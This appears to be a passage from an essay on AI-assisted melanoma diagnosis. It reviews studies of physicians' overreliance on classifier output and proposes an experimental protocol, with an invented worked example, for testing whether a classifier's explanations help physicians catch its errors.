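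The AI's accuracy matters as well as its explanations. Xu and colleagues trained an AI to perform similarly on light and dark skin, and found that it roughly halved the gap in lay participants' accuracy between the two. They compare this with a 2024 study by Groh and colleagues, in which primary care physicians' gap narrowed with a tool that was 84% accurate but widened with one that was 47% accurate. Results from a test with an unusually good classifier may therefore be a poor guide to what happens with patients for whom it works badly.

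### Whether the physician or the classifier goes first

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants first answered before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. In half of the conditions, called "human first", participants answered, saw the suggestion and then answered again. In the "AI first" conditions, they saw the suggestion before answering, then reconsidered with it hidden. Kempt and Nagel had worried that physicians who see the machine's diagnosis first would construct their own to fit it.

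According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse results in both groups when the AI was wrong, but the detailed results are less clear. Final accuracy over all cases did not differ between the two orders for lay people or physicians. More participants were deferential when they saw the AI first, but the increase of about eight points among lay people was not significant.

The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who saw written rationales. The study had eight combinations of display and order, so if the team divided the 153 physicians evenly, each combination had about 19 of them. A 19-point difference would then represent fewer than four physicians.

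There are also reasons beyond these results to have the physician answer first. If she records her credence before she sees the output, she can tell what the output added, and it is harder for her to count the same asymmetry twice. Recording it is probably not worth the time for lesions she would biopsy whatever the classifier said.

A physician who has already committed to "nevus" before seeing the software's result may also be less willing to accept a different answer than one who is still undecided. A human-first study could therefore underestimate overreliance in a clinic where the software displays its result as soon as the nurse takes the photograph.

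### Results from radiology

Some of the best controlled experiments have studied radiologists. In one by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing a network's probabilities didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. This suggests that showing radiologists a number isn't enough if they combine it badly with their own evidence.

Senoner and colleagues' study of highlighted regions on chest X-rays is the most encouraging result for explanations, because the radiologists both accepted more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones. Neither the dermatologists in the 2024 study nor the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment did both.

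The task may explain the difference. A chest X-ray covers a large area, so a highlight can draw a radiologist's attention to a shadow she hadn't noticed or show her that the software has marked a harmless rib. A physician examining a single mole already knows where to look, so she learns much less from a red patch on it. An explanation seems most likely to reduce overreliance when it directs the reader to evidence she can judge for herself. For melanoma, that favours a specific, visible claim such as "grey area at the lower left" over a general one such as "asymmetric".

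### A protocol for testing an explanation

To test the explanation for the asymmetric lesion, a developer should randomly assign physicians to four groups. The first gets no AI. The second gets the classifier's probability of melanoma. The third gets the probability and the classifier's reasons, which the developer has already tested for faithfulness. The fourth gets the probability and sham reasons, written by a language model given the photograph and the result but nothing from inside the classifier. Each physician stays in one group, so the order in which physicians see the conditions can't affect the comparison.

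The sham group shows whether it matters that the reasons are the classifier's own. If sham reasons raise accuracy, confidence and trust as much as faithful ones do, the effect comes from having something plausible to read. Faithful reasons should help physicians more when the classifier is wrong, because they sometimes reveal the mistake.

The test therefore needs wrong outputs. They should be the classifier's real mistakes, since a developer who simply reverses some of its answers will produce absurd ones that any dermatologist would reject. She can add mistakes with a known cause by pasting ink into photographs until the classifier changes its answer. She should also vary the reasons separately from the outputs:

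| | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | A melanoma flagged for a grey area that is there | A melanoma flagged for a grey area that is not there |
| **Wrong output** | A nevus flagged for ink, with "ink" listed | A nevus flagged for ink, with "asymmetry" listed |

A physician who reads explanations critically should discount the output when the list includes "ink". She should also become more doubtful when the grey area is missing, even though the output is right. A simple accuracy score would penalise her for that doubt. Looking at each cell separately shows whether she is responding to the reasons or only to the word "melanoma". All lesions must come from archives with known diagnoses, so that no patient is at risk, and the researchers should tell the physicians afterwards which outputs and reasons were false.

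The share of melanomas in the test set should be close to the share in a clinic. Both dermatologist studies used sets that were half melanoma. In such a set, a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% is right about 80% of the lesions it flags. Where 5% of lesions are melanomas, it is right about only 17% of them. A physician who learns to accept flags during the test would learn a habit that fails in practice. The developer should tell every group the true share, because a physician can't form a sensible credence without a pretest probability.

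This makes the experiment large. If each physician assesses 100 lesions, only five are melanomas, and the classifier misses one of them. The researchers need about 400 readings of missed melanomas in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in how often physicians biopsy them. Participants in the pilot for the eye-tracking study tired when they viewed more than 20 images, so 100 lesions would take five sessions. One way to keep the experiment smaller is to add a separate set of lesions with many missed melanomas and report its results separately, as a test under unusual conditions.

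For each lesion, physicians should estimate the probability of melanoma from 0% to 100% and choose between reassurance, monitoring and biopsy. Half of the physicians in the three AI groups should also answer before they see the AI's output. Comparing the two halves shows whether committing to an answer first changes the result. The researchers can report Brier scores, changes of mind in each direction, and overreliance, counting missed melanomas separately from false alarms.

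The table below uses invented results for 1,000 lesions, 50 of them melanomas, to show why the breakdown matters. For simplicity, it omits the sham group and assumes that physicians either biopsy a lesion or send the patient home. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, so it misclassifies 200 lesions.

| | No AI | Probability only | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas the classifier flagged: biopsied, of 40 | 32 | 36 | 37 |
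| Melanomas the classifier missed: biopsied, of 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless lesions it cleared: patient sent home, of 760 | 570 | 646 | 722 |
| Harmless lesions it flagged: patient sent home, of 190 | 114 | 76 | 57 |
| **Correct decisions** | 72.3% | 76.4% | 81.7% |
| **Decisions that matched a wrong output, of 200** | 79 (40%) | 118 (59%) | 142 (71%) |
| **Melanomas sent home** | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| **Needless biopsies** | 266 | 228 | 171 |

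The reasons raise accuracy by five points over the probability alone, but they also raise agreement with wrong outputs from 59% to 71%. Physicians who don't see the classifier's answers still make the same mistakes 40% of the time (first column), so only the agreement above 40% is due to the software.

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from harmless lesions, which are 95% of the total. Compared with the probability alone, adding the reasons spares 57 patients a needless biopsy, but physicians also send four more patients home with a melanoma, mainly because they stop questioning the classifier when its result is "benign". If a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the total harm is 475 units without AI, 380 with the probability alone and 399 with the reasons. On these figures, the clinic should use the classifier but leave out this explanation, at least for benign results,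 until the developer finds one that doesn't lead physicians to abandon a correct suspicion.
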